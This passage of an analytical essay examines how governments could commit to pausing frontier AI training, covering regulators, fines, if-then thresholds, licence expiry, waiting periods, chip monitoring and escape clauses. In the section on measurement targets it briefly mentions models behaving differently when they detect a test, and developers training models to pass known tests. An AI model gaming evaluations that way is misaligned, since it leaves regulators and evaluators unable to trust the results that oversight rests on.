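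Israel and Hungary created stronger bodies, then abolished or weakened them. From 2001, Israel's Commission for Future Generations could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which allowed it to delay legislation. Some members of parliament resented the interference and the expense. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, they did not appoint another and later abolished the post. Hungary's commissioner, elected in 2008, could investigate complaints and take part in court cases. In 2012, a new constitutional order made the commissioner a deputy to a general ombudsman, with much weaker powers.

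Advisory units inside government have struggled too. Boston (2016), in *Governing for the Future*, describes two long-term policy units, one in Australia and one in Britain, that became less useful to ministers the more they worked on distant problems and met more opposition the more they challenged accepted thinking. Both also tried to help with daily business, but governments abolished both. New Zealand created a similar group around 1990. A new prime minister closed it barely a year later, while an older group that gave the prime minister short-term advice survived.

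The two commissioners who could obstruct others' plans lost their powers, while the Finnish committee, which can only advise, has lasted for more than thirty years. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, and Hungary's government was weakening many other checks at the time. But an AI regulator with the power to stop a profitable training run would probably face more attempts to abolish it than an institute that publishes reports would.

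### What today's AI bodies can do

The European Union, Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests advanced AI models, but their legal powers differ greatly.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | European Commission | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department |
| Access to models | Can require information and test models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
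| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |
| Power to fine | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model on the European market. These powers are better suited to enforcing a pause in releases than a pause in training, because the training may take place outside Europe.

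None of the three has the independence of a central bank. The British and American institutes belong to departments that also promote their countries' technology industries, and ministers can change their tasks without a new law. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which wants Europe's AI industry to grow. In Rogoff's terms, these governments have hired technical experts but still set the priorities themselves.

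### Looking for a number to aim at

Inflation suits delegation to a central bank because a statistics office measures it every month and the bank can influence it. Emissions are somewhat harder to count, but their connection to climate damage is known. Nothing in AI safety is both easy to measure and known to be connected to the harm. Regulators would most like to limit the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can observe that chance, and a decade without a catastrophe is consistent with either a tiny risk or a large risk and good luck.

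Training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, is the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon. A regulator could set compute budgets years ahead and check them against data centre records. But the same amount of compute produces better models every year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models that would have needed eight times the limit when it was set.

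Test results measure the danger more directly, but developers can train models to do well on known tests, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. The number of reported accidents could fall because companies report fewer of them, even if just as many happen. A regulator could instead have targets for its own work, such as inspecting every training run above a certain size or detecting a breach of a pause within a month. It could meet these targets and still miss the main danger, but outsiders could check whether it was doing the work.

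The regulator would therefore need freedom to revise its limits as models change, which makes the choice of people more important. Rogoff's remedy depends on the appointee's character, unlike Svensson's, which depends on a number. As Muscatelli warned, a government might appoint someone who turns out to be far more or less cautious than it thought. If a regulator counted harm from AI at three times its true size, it would order the pause in the main example even if the true benefit were only 4. It would calculate a gain of 1.4, from −10 + (0.95 × 12), when the country would in fact lose more than 6.

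### Keeping the regulator in place

An independent regulator is useful only if the government cannot easily replace it when the pause is due. About one in ten central banks faces political pressure at any given time, and such pressure tends to accompany higher inflation. Legal protection against removal depends on the courts' willingness to uphold it. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several US commissions whom Congress had meant to protect from dismissal, and tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve.

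Long, overlapping terms slow a political takeover of an independent body. The Federal Reserve's board has seven members with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president who serves four years fills only two seats. Terms this long would be riskier for an AI body, where a member's expertise could be out of date well before the term ended.

Companies could also win over a regulator without help from ministers. AI developers pay far more than governments do, so officials may hope to work for them later, and an agency that tests models only with developers' agreement has reason to avoid upsetting them. Parliament could require officials to wait before joining a developer, give the agency a legal right to test models, and fund it for several years at a time. But a waiting period would make hiring harder, and an agency without people who understand the models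 would depend even more on what companies told it.

Letting ministers overrule the regulator may help, provided they have to do it openly. The British Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but each order lapses within 28 days unless Parliament approves it. No government has ever used this power. In the main example, the same arrangement would preserve the pause if ministers would lose more than 2.02 from the embarrassment of an override.

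## Triggers, penalties and investments that make a promise costly to break

A government that keeps the power to decide whether to pause can still use commitment devices to try to hold itself to a pause. It can set a penalty for refusing, specify in advance what will trigger the pause, make permission to train expire unless renewed, or spend money now on things that make a later pause easier. Whether any of these devices works depends on who enforces it and how easily a government can cancel it.

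### Penalties that arrive too late

In the main example, a government with a β of 0.6 refuses the pause unless refusing brings an immediate fine of more than 2.02. If the fine is due one period later, the government gives it a weight of only 0.57, so the fine must exceed 2.02/0.57 = 3.54. If there is a 50% chance that anyone will collect the fine, these thresholds double to 4.04 and 7.09.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that missed its emissions target for 2008–2012 had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. Because this penalty came late, the government in the example would count each missing tonne as only 1.3 × 0.57 = 0.74 tonnes, and would prefer to miss the target. The surcharge would have to exceed 75 per cent to change that preference. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty,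 and faced no penalty.

Governments are reluctant to punish each other. European Union rules allow fines for member states that run excessive deficits, but in 2016 the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. Ministers who vote on such a fine know that their own country could face one later.

A state can fine a company more easily, but the fine has to be in proportion to what the company gains. New York's maximum fine of $3 million for repeated violations of its RAISE Act is less than half an hour's revenue for Anthropic. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A developer that expected a forbidden training run to put it months ahead might consider even that worth paying. Still, some penalty is better than none. Dario Amodei has compared outside evaluators working inside Anthropic to bank examiners, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace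 the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

Deposits avoid the problem of collecting a fine, because the enforcer already holds the money. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who received the offer were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. US coal companies must post a bond before they start mining. The regulator can use the bond to repair the land if the company abandons it, though some bonds have been too small. A government could give a deposit to an international body, which would return the money when the government paused. In the example, a deposit of 2.02 would be enough if the refund came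 on the day of the pause, but it would have to be 3.54 if the refund came a period later.

Liability has the worst timing, since a company pays only after someone has suffered harm and won in court. With the same β and δ as in the example, a bill of 100 that arrives five periods from now feels like 46. Compulsory insurance can bring part of the cost forward, because the premium is due now and rises with the risk. Under the legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026, companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed all the new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But no company can pay out more than it owns, and legislators can shield an industry they favour, as the US Congress did in 1957 when it capped the liability of nuclear power companies.

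### Promises that rival companies enforce

Companies might also punish each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two developers that can take safety precautions or skip them. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The race is short, so the prize for winning far outweighs anything the developers earn along the way.

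If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the chance of disaster:

- Above 78 per cent (1 − 1/3s), developers tend to take precautions without any outside pressure.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if both took precautions, but the habit of skipping them spreads.
- Below 33 per cent (1 − 1/s), they do better by taking the risk.

Punishing every developer that skips precautions helps in the middle range but discourages worthwhile risks in the lowest range, and a regulator may not know which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both sign. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to sign. If a signatory cheats, either an outside institution slows it down or the other signatory does, which slows both of them. In one version, retaliation cuts the cheater's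 speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the retaliator's from 1 to 0.7.

Han and colleagues find that enforceable pledges improve the outcome in all three ranges, and that in the middle range they produce more safe behaviour than punishment alone. Careful developers sign because the pledge protects them from being the only ones taking care. The pledge needs sanctions because other developers sign and race anyway, hoping to exploit their careful rivals.

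Several of the model's assumptions make this result optimistic for frontier AI. Signatories can see whether their partner took precautions, but real developers can hide much of their internal work. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its gains but nobody else is harmed, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can be worth taking in the model. The modelled developers also belong to a large population and copy the most successful strategies, whereas only a few companies lead in AI.

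It is also unclear how one company could lawfully slow another down. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions from competition law so that companies can cooperate on safety.

Amodei describes a milder sanction that companies already use. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Losing a good candidate hurts a company immediately, so the sanction might influence even a present-biased one. But thezvi notes that applicants who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much its practices matter to them. The sanction also disappears if a company that cares less about safety can offer more money.

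### Agreeing on what counts as crossing a threshold

An if-then commitment shifts the argument from whether to pause to whether a model has met a condition. Karnofsky's 2024 proposal used the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, its developer must keep users from easily getting such help, or delay the model if that isn't possible. To keep this promise, the developer has to test for the ability before it becomes dangerous and prepare the safeguards in advance.

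Testers cannot ask novices to build real weapons, so they use substitutes such as written problems and harmless laboratory tasks. Suppose a commitment sets the threshold at solving half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a model solves 18 of the 40 in the test. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. Because that range includes the threshold, the result cannot settle a dispute between the developer and a critic over whether the model has crossed it.

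A commitment can prevent disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold by stating who has to prove what. If the developer must show, with the usual 95 per cent margin of error, that the model is below the threshold, a score of 15 or more triggers the safeguards. If someone else must show that the model is above it, the trigger is 26. For scores from 15 to 25, whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic put that burden on itself in May 2025, when it adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. A developer can avoid a trigger by not running the test, unless the commitment counts a missing result as a failure.

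OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry on the same day as Amodei's outline. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still supervise what the models do.

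OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Anyone can write a perplexity figure into an agreement, unlike a judgement about whether AI is dangerous.

But Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer close to the limit could therefore make its model more capable without changing its score. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. These might detect some of what perplexity misses, but they would bring back disputes about how to interpret the results.

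Altman and Brockman also do not say where their proposal's first limit should be, who would check and enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They argue that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same, which is a good reason to have someone check.

### Making permission expire

Suppose a law allows ministers to pause AI training. If they do nothing, training continues. If the law instead makes every training licence expire on the date of the pause, training stops unless they act. Ministers could get either result under either law, but acting takes effort and often requires other people's agreement. If three bodies must consent to any action, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing, ministers will act only one time in eight. The pause would then happen 12.5 per cent of the time under the first law and 87.5 per cent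 under the second.

A required procedure can change the choice of even a single decision-maker. The government in the main example would renew the licences if doing so carried no penalty. It would let them expire if it first had to publish a finding that the models were safe and defend it in a parliamentary vote, and the embarrassment reduced its payoff by more than 2.02. The procedure would act as an immediate penalty that nobody has to enforce.

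Changing the default has constrained legislators, but not for long. In 2011, the US Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that would begin unless its members agreed on a better way to reduce the deficit. They failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013. But Congress relaxed the spending limits that December and three more times by 2019. Automatic cuts to Medicare's fees for doctors were even less effective, since Congress overrode them 17 times.

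A waiting period is weaker than a licensing requirement because it runs out. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, repeatedly asked for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. By late 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in other countries. The delay protected Americans only because one official kept renewing it. In 1962, Congress required companies to get approval before selling a new medicine.

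### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei calls his November text "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Two of its five principles, a speed limit on AI that improves AI and a requirement to pace development, directly concern timing. The other three would give regulators the information they need through risk assessments, audits, and evaluators with the same kind of access as employees.

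Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, while Anthropic is starting with 14. If a company produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12 per cent of that time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 50 to 75 per cent. The company could use its older models while it waited, so research would slow down by less than those percentages. The effect could still be considerable, since METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models to improve nearly twice as fast.

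The waiting period suits a present-biased company better than a single long pause because each wait is short and the company can plan for it. But like the waiting period in the 1938 medicines law, it ends whether or not anyone has found the product safe. Its value would depend on what evaluators did with the time and whether regulators could step in before it ended.

Companies could also evade the rule by relabelling their work. Anthropic exempts research on alignment, security and safety from its 14-day wait, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what belongs in those categories. Much research advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Evaluators inside the company could check how staff classified their work, but only if the law gave them the right to see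 that work and penalised false labels.

Reports of the pacing principle leave unclear who would have to act. La Nacion's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a power for regulators to block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. The September version of Amodei's plan was closer to the second description, because it would have required evidence of specific safety properties before a model could continue past a checkpoint. Legislators would have to choose whether an agency must object to stop a model or approve it before it can proceed. An agency with too few staff would let models through under the first rule and delay them under the second.

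Amodei wants the law because voluntary commitments can fail if even one company withdraws. According to InfoCom, he also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. This would make the rules harder to undo, since stricter state laws would stay in force if a later Congress repealed the federal law, unless it overrode those too.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stronger measure, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The ban would not expire after a waiting period or lift when a developer passed a test, so a government that changed its mind would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. Amodei's outline would mostly slow AI development and give regulators chances to intervene, which is less restrictive than a pause but might last longer.

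### Making the later choice cheaper

Penalties and licences need someone to enforce them when the pause is due, but an investment can work without an enforcer because it changes what a future government will want to do. Harstad studies a policymaker who foresees that later policymakers will put too little weight on the future, and who can influence their decisions by investing in technology. He recommends subsidies for "green" technology, which makes it cheaper to cut pollution, and taxes on "brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, which makes pollution more profitable. He recommends them even if there is no other reason to intervene, such as benefits that spill over to other companies.

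For a pause, the equivalent of green technology is anything that lowers its cost by the time it is due. In the main example, the government will pause if the cost falls from 10 to just below 7.98, a saving of 2.02. Judged one period ahead, it is willing to pay the following for tools that achieve this:

- If it expects to pause anyway: 0.57 × 2.02 = 1.15
- If it knows it would otherwise refuse: 0.57 × (13.3 − 7.98) = 3.03

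The first figure counts only the direct saving. The second counts the whole value of the pause, which the government would lose without the tools. Harstad measures the difference by

s* = (total effect of the investment / direct effect) − 1

Here s* is 3.03/1.15 − 1, or about 1.63. Private investors would pay only for the direct saving of 1.15, so if the tools cost 3, a subsidy would have to cover the remaining 1.85. With a β of 1, the government would carry out the pause anyway, so the two effects would be equal and s* would be zero.

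The stronger the bias, the more the cost of a pause has to fall. A government plans a pause only if its discounted benefit exceeds its cost, so cutting the cost to β times its original level is always enough to make the government carry it out. With a β of 0.6, the required cut is at most 40 per cent. Harstad cites research that puts people's discount rate at 15 per cent in the short term and 3.8 per cent in the long term. Over a year, this corresponds to a β of about 0.9, so a 10 per cent cut would be enough. Tools that lower the cost only slightly could therefore counteract ordinary individual bias, but stronger political bias would require much larger cuts.

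Harstad also finds that basic research should get a larger subsidy than later stages such as installing wind turbines. Research influences what companies build, which influences what a later government chooses, so its effect multiplies. The finding requires discount rates that keep falling the further ahead people look, so it does not hold in the β–δ model, where the rate falls only once, after the present period. The case for subsidies holds in both models, but the case for subsidizing basic research more heavily depends on which one describes governments better.

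Evaluation tools are good candidates for a subsidy. If regulators can quickly tell which systems are dangerous, they can stop only those, which lowers the economic cost of a pause. Better security protects the pause's benefit by preventing rivals from stealing a model while its developer holds it back. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its training delay, and those repairs will remain useful if it has to pause again. Equipment for checking whether other countries have stopped may take years to develop, so a government that waits until a pause is due may not have it in time.

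By the same reasoning, data centres that can easily switch from training models to serving customers would be better than those useful only for training. But many investments can both help and hinder a pause. Developers can use a good evaluation to find a model's weaknesses and improve it, which makes continued development more profitable and a pause more expensive.

Harstad's argument also implies a tax on adaptation, because governments that can cope with climate damage have less reason to prevent it. The AI equivalent would be to discourage defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks so that a later government felt more pressure to pause. That would be reckless unless the government were very sure that the pause would happen and work.

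Solar power is an encouraging precedent. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere helped to cut its cost by around 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and many governments with little interest in the climate now build it because it is cheap. Research findings are also hard to undo, because people still know them after a later government cancels the programme. Pausing AI is unlikely to become profitable as solar power did, so investments would have to address a smaller part of the problem or be combined with other commitment devices.

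### What makes restraint credible between countries

The political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can show another that it is serious. It can tie its hands, so that backing down later would hurt it, or it can sink costs, spending money now that a bluffer would not want to spend. A public promise ties a leader's hands only if voters punish leaders who break their word. Michael Tomz (2007) found in survey experiments that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who never made the threat. Americans might react less strongly to a broken promise about AI training, because the breach would do most of them no visible harm.

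Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. High compliance with those treaties is therefore weak evidence that governments would comply with an agreement that requires a real sacrifice.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, required industries to change. Members stopped trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost business immediately. Substitutes were also becoming available, which made it cheaper to comply. An AI treaty could similarly restrict the sale of advanced chips to countries outside it.

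InfoCom reports that Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end China's remote access to data centres. He argues that a larger lead would let American companies develop models more carefully. But restrictions that apply regardless of China's behaviour give it no extra reason to pause. They would be an incentive only if the United States offered to relax them in return for verifiable restraint.

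Lifland doubts that an American slowdown could make the risk very small, because he thinks it would have to last many years and the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In Fearon's terms, the initial pause sinks a cost. China could use the pause to catch up before negotiating, which weakens it as a signal.

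Treaties also have exit clauses. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Six months is a short warning for a permanent ban, but it would cover half of a one-year pause.

### What monitoring chips could establish

Inspectors have to find out enough to detect cheating without learning secrets that would help their own side compete. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict helps explain why arms control agreements are so rare. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. Checking AI development by reading a company's code would reveal its most valuable methods, so many proposals concentrate on chips.

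Large training runs are hard to hide if inspectors know where the chips are. About 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would need three months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that defines the models covered by New York's law. They would use about 40 to 50 megawatts of electricity. Few companies can make such chips, so governments could record who receives new ones.

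Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with what the developer had declared. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 5 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This sampling would not detect chips that the developer had hidden elsewhere.

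How much monitoring could establish depends on what the parties have promised:

| Promise | What chip monitoring could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Large groups of chips training together for months | Runs on undeclared chips; smaller runs with better methods |
| No reinforcement learning | How heavily the developer is using its chips | Whether a model is practising tasks or serving customers |
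| A 60 to 90-day wait before a model helps with research | That the model is running | What employees are using it for |
| Safeguards that match a model's abilities | Very little | Whether the safeguards work |

Chips are therefore most useful for verifying a limit on large training runs. They are much less useful for verifying a waiting period like Amodei's, because a model designing its successor can put the same load on a data centre as one writing ordinary software. Someone inside the company would have to look at what its staff were doing. American evaluators might do this in American companies, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors watch its researchers at work.

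## What binding a future government costs

The penalties, licences and inspections that stop a future government from abandoning a good pause can also stop it from abandoning a bad one. The harm depends on how likely the pause is to turn out badly and on whether anyone outside the government can tell if it has.

### Commitment against flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this trade-off with a person who plans their savings, will later learn how much they need to spend, and will also be tempted to spend too much. When planning, the person values spending c now and keeping k for later at

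θU(c) + W(k)

Here θ is the size of the immediate need, and U and W measure the satisfaction from spending now and later. When the time comes to spend, the person values the same choice at θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1.

A person who knew their future spending needs (θ) would do best to fix their spending in advance, and a person with no present bias (β = 1) would do best to leave the choice open. Someone who is both uncertain about their needs and tempted to overspend has to compromise, because a limit strict enough to prevent all overspending will sometimes prevent spending they need.

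If outsiders could verify θ, the person's level of need, a contract could specify the right spending for every level, and temptation would do no harm. In the model, though, only the person knows θ, and a tempted person has reason to exaggerate it. Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement then includes a minimum level of saving and, under a condition on how needs vary, requires no other rule. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger.

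The same mathematics applies to a government that knows better than its citizens what public services are worth but likes spending more than they do. Under the same condition, the best constitution caps spending and leaves the government free below the cap. A ceiling on the size of AI training runs would work similarly.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected part of the original paper's analysis by showing that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste. For example, a person might be allowed to spend more only if they also throw some money away, which is worth doing only if the need is real. Halac and Yared, who study a present-biased government facing shocks that persist from one period to the next, note that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency. Neither can a law about AI, because lawmakers know even less about what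 might happen.

### When the pause might be a mistake

In the main example, the pause costs 10 and brings a benefit of 14 one period later. Suppose instead that the benefit will be 14 with probability q and only 2 otherwise, and ministers learn which just before the pause is due. Without present bias, the pause is worth −10 + (0.95 × 14) = +3.3 in the good case and −10 + (0.95 × 2) = −8.1 in the bad one. Ministers with a β of 0.6 value it at −2.02 and −8.86, so if they have discretion they refuse to pause in both cases, and the country neither gains nor loses.

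If q is the probability of the good case, an unconditional duty to pause is worth 3.3q − 8.1(1 − q) on average relative to discretion, so it is better only if q is above 8.1/11.4, or about 71 per cent. A perfectly reliable trigger, which requires a pause only in the good case, is worth 3.3q on average and so is better than discretion whenever q is above zero.

Real triggers make mistakes. Let m be the chance that the trigger misses a worthwhile pause, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when the pause is not worthwhile. Its average value is then

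3.3q(1 − m) − 8.1(1 − q)f

The table compares an unconditional duty with three triggers. Discretion is worth 0 throughout.

| Chance that the pause is worthwhile (q) | Unconditional duty | Reliable trigger | 20% missed, 10% false alarms | 20% missed, 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5.82 | +0.66 | −0.12 | −1.42 |
| 50% | −2.40 | +1.65 | +0.92 | +0.11 |
| 90% | +2.16 | +2.97 | +2.30 | +2.13 |

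If worthwhile pauses are rare, even a trigger with a false-alarm rate of only 10 per cent does more harm than good, because there are far more occasions for a false alarm than real dangers to catch. If worthwhile pauses are very likely, the government would do slightly better to commit itself unconditionally than to rely on a poor trigger.

In this example, a much larger danger does not justify a much more sensitive trigger, because ministers would pause without any commitment once the benefit exceeded about 17.5. Above that level, even 0.57 of the benefit would outweigh the cost. Binding ministers can therefore add at most about 6.7, while a pointless pause can lose 10. But binding them could be worth far more if they underestimate the danger, or if companies' investment or lobbying stops them from pausing.

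### Putting a price on leaving

An escape clause can use what ministers know even if nobody else can verify it. Suppose they may cancel the pause by accepting an immediate penalty of 4. They will then go ahead with the pause if −10 + 0.57b is greater than −4, where b is the benefit, so b must be above 10.5. The pause becomes worthwhile for the country at the same point. The right penalty for a pause of this form is its cost multiplied by (1 − β).

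Nobody knows β precisely. If ministers' β were 0.9, the right penalty would be 1, and a penalty of 4 would make them pause for benefits as low as about 7. The two cases above leave much more room for error, since any penalty between 2.02 and 8.86 would make ministers with a β of 0.6 pause in the good case and cancel in the bad one.

The effect of a penalty also depends on who bears it. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, analysed governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but may change it in a crisis. He argues that a penalty borne by society as a whole cannot give policymakers the right incentives, so it has to fall on them personally. His example is a salary cut that returns the money to the government's budget. For a pause, the personal penalty could be lost votes or a damaged reputation.

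Obstfeld's main finding is that the same escape clause can lead to several outcomes, some of them far worse than an exchange rate the government can never change. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes devaluation more tempting. The earlier data centre example has the same weakness, because the pause was worth +3 if companies expected it and −2 if they did not. A penalty of 1 for cancelling would leave both outcomes possible. A penalty above 2 would make the government pause either way, so companies would have no reason to build the extra capacity.

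### When the exception swallows the rule

An escape clause has to define an emergency, and a vague definition is easy to abuse. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of a central bank told to keep inflation at 2 per cent except in circumstances such as war, a bank run or a natural disaster. No list of exceptions can be complete, so the instructions have to allow for other good reasons, and a politician may then count an approaching election as one.

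In Lohmann's account, an audience can prevent this if it punishes unjustified departures and excuses justified ones. Voters can remove a government, but few follow the details closely enough to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Specialists can tell the difference but have little power to punish. Germany's central bank regularly missed the monetary targets it had announced each year since 1973, and its reputation survived because it explained the misses to experts who understood them. A government that ended an AI pause early would similarly need evaluators who had seen the evidence and voters who cared what those evaluators thought.

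The power to override a rule can also affect decisions without anyone using it. In Lohmann's 1992 model, a politician appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do, but can overrule the banker at a cost. When a large shock comes, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. An AI regulator might likewise shorten a pause or exempt some companies to keep ministers from stepping in. No British government has used its power to give the Bank of England orders on interest rates, but that power may still have influenced the Bank's decisions.

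AI companies' escape clauses have had a weaker safeguard than this, because the companies decided when the conditions were met and could rewrite them, as Anthropic did. A public law could instead let ministers request an exit, require an independent body to publish its view of the evidence, and leave the decision to parliament.

Lohmann also recommends borrowing from German engineering the idea of a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. A law could let parliament suspend the limit on training while audits, incident reports and inspections continued. If the limit turned out to be a mistake, the country could drop it without dismantling everything else.

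### Whether one majority may bind the next

Even a well-designed commitment raises a question of democratic principle. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a government that rests on consent can justify a constitution that limits what later citizens may consent to. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. Some rules that are hard to change thus protect future choices, because later generations could not govern themselves if every vote reopened the question of who may vote and how to count the votes.

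The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, rejected the comparison with Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Ulysses knew that his later wish would be a kind of madness. Kis reports Waldron as arguing that people in politics disagree in good faith, and that the earlier majority's opinion is no more truly the community's own than the later majority's. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, whereas the community hands part of the decision to judges, who have to interpret abstract principles.

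The political theorist Jon Elster, who did much to popularise the comparison, came to doubt it too. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, with the remark that people in politics only want to tie someone else's hands, not their own. Elster thought this was overstated but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. The suspicion is fair for a deferred pause, since the ministers who announce it may expect their opponents to be in office when it takes effect.

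Kis tries to defend self-binding by dropping the assumption that the later decision-maker is irrational. People who disagree about policy can still agree that one procedure is more likely than another to produce good decisions, for instance because its participants are better informed. That agreement gives them reason to commit themselves to the procedure. This argument supports a duty to examine the evidence before resuming AI training more strongly than a duty to pause for ten years whatever the evidence shows.

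Waldron's remedy for brief temptation is a delay that leaves the decision with the majority, and a delay would be enough in the main example. Suppose any government can cancel the pause, but only with one period's notice. A government with a β of 0.6 then has to decide while both the cost and the benefit are still in the future, so it values the pause at +1.88 and keeps it. If it already knows that the benefit will be only 2, it values the pause at 0.57 × −8.1 = −4.62 and cancels it. A new majority that really opposes the pause can also end it, one period late.

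A notice period prevents ministers from acting on what they learn after the deadline, and it works only if they cannot repeal it overnight. Some legal systems make that hard to guarantee. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* points out that constitutions can make it harder for governments to commit themselves by granting them powers they cannot give up. It describes sovereigns as having to avoid committing themselves either too little or too much.

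### What an irreversible deployment leaves to successors

A government that allows AI development to continue also makes decisions for its successors. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, no later majority can recall every copy. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be no later majority able to govern. Anyone who objects to a pause because it binds future voters should apply the same objection to these outcomes.

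Suppose releasing a system is worth +5 if it is safe and −20 if it is not, nobody can reverse the release, and one more period of testing would show whether the system is safe. With a δ of 0.95, testing first is better if the chance that the system is unsafe exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after a loss of only 2, that threshold would rise to about 11 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore much weaker for a model that customers can use only through its developer's computers, although withdrawal may be difficult once businesses depend on it. The case for waiting is weaker still if further testing would reveal little.

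Pauses also have irreversible effects. People may die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure, and a country that loses its technical lead may never regain it. A pause of a few months leaves future governments more options than publishing a dangerous model does, but a pause of several decades may leave them no more options than releasing a model that its developer can withdraw.

### A pause that never ends

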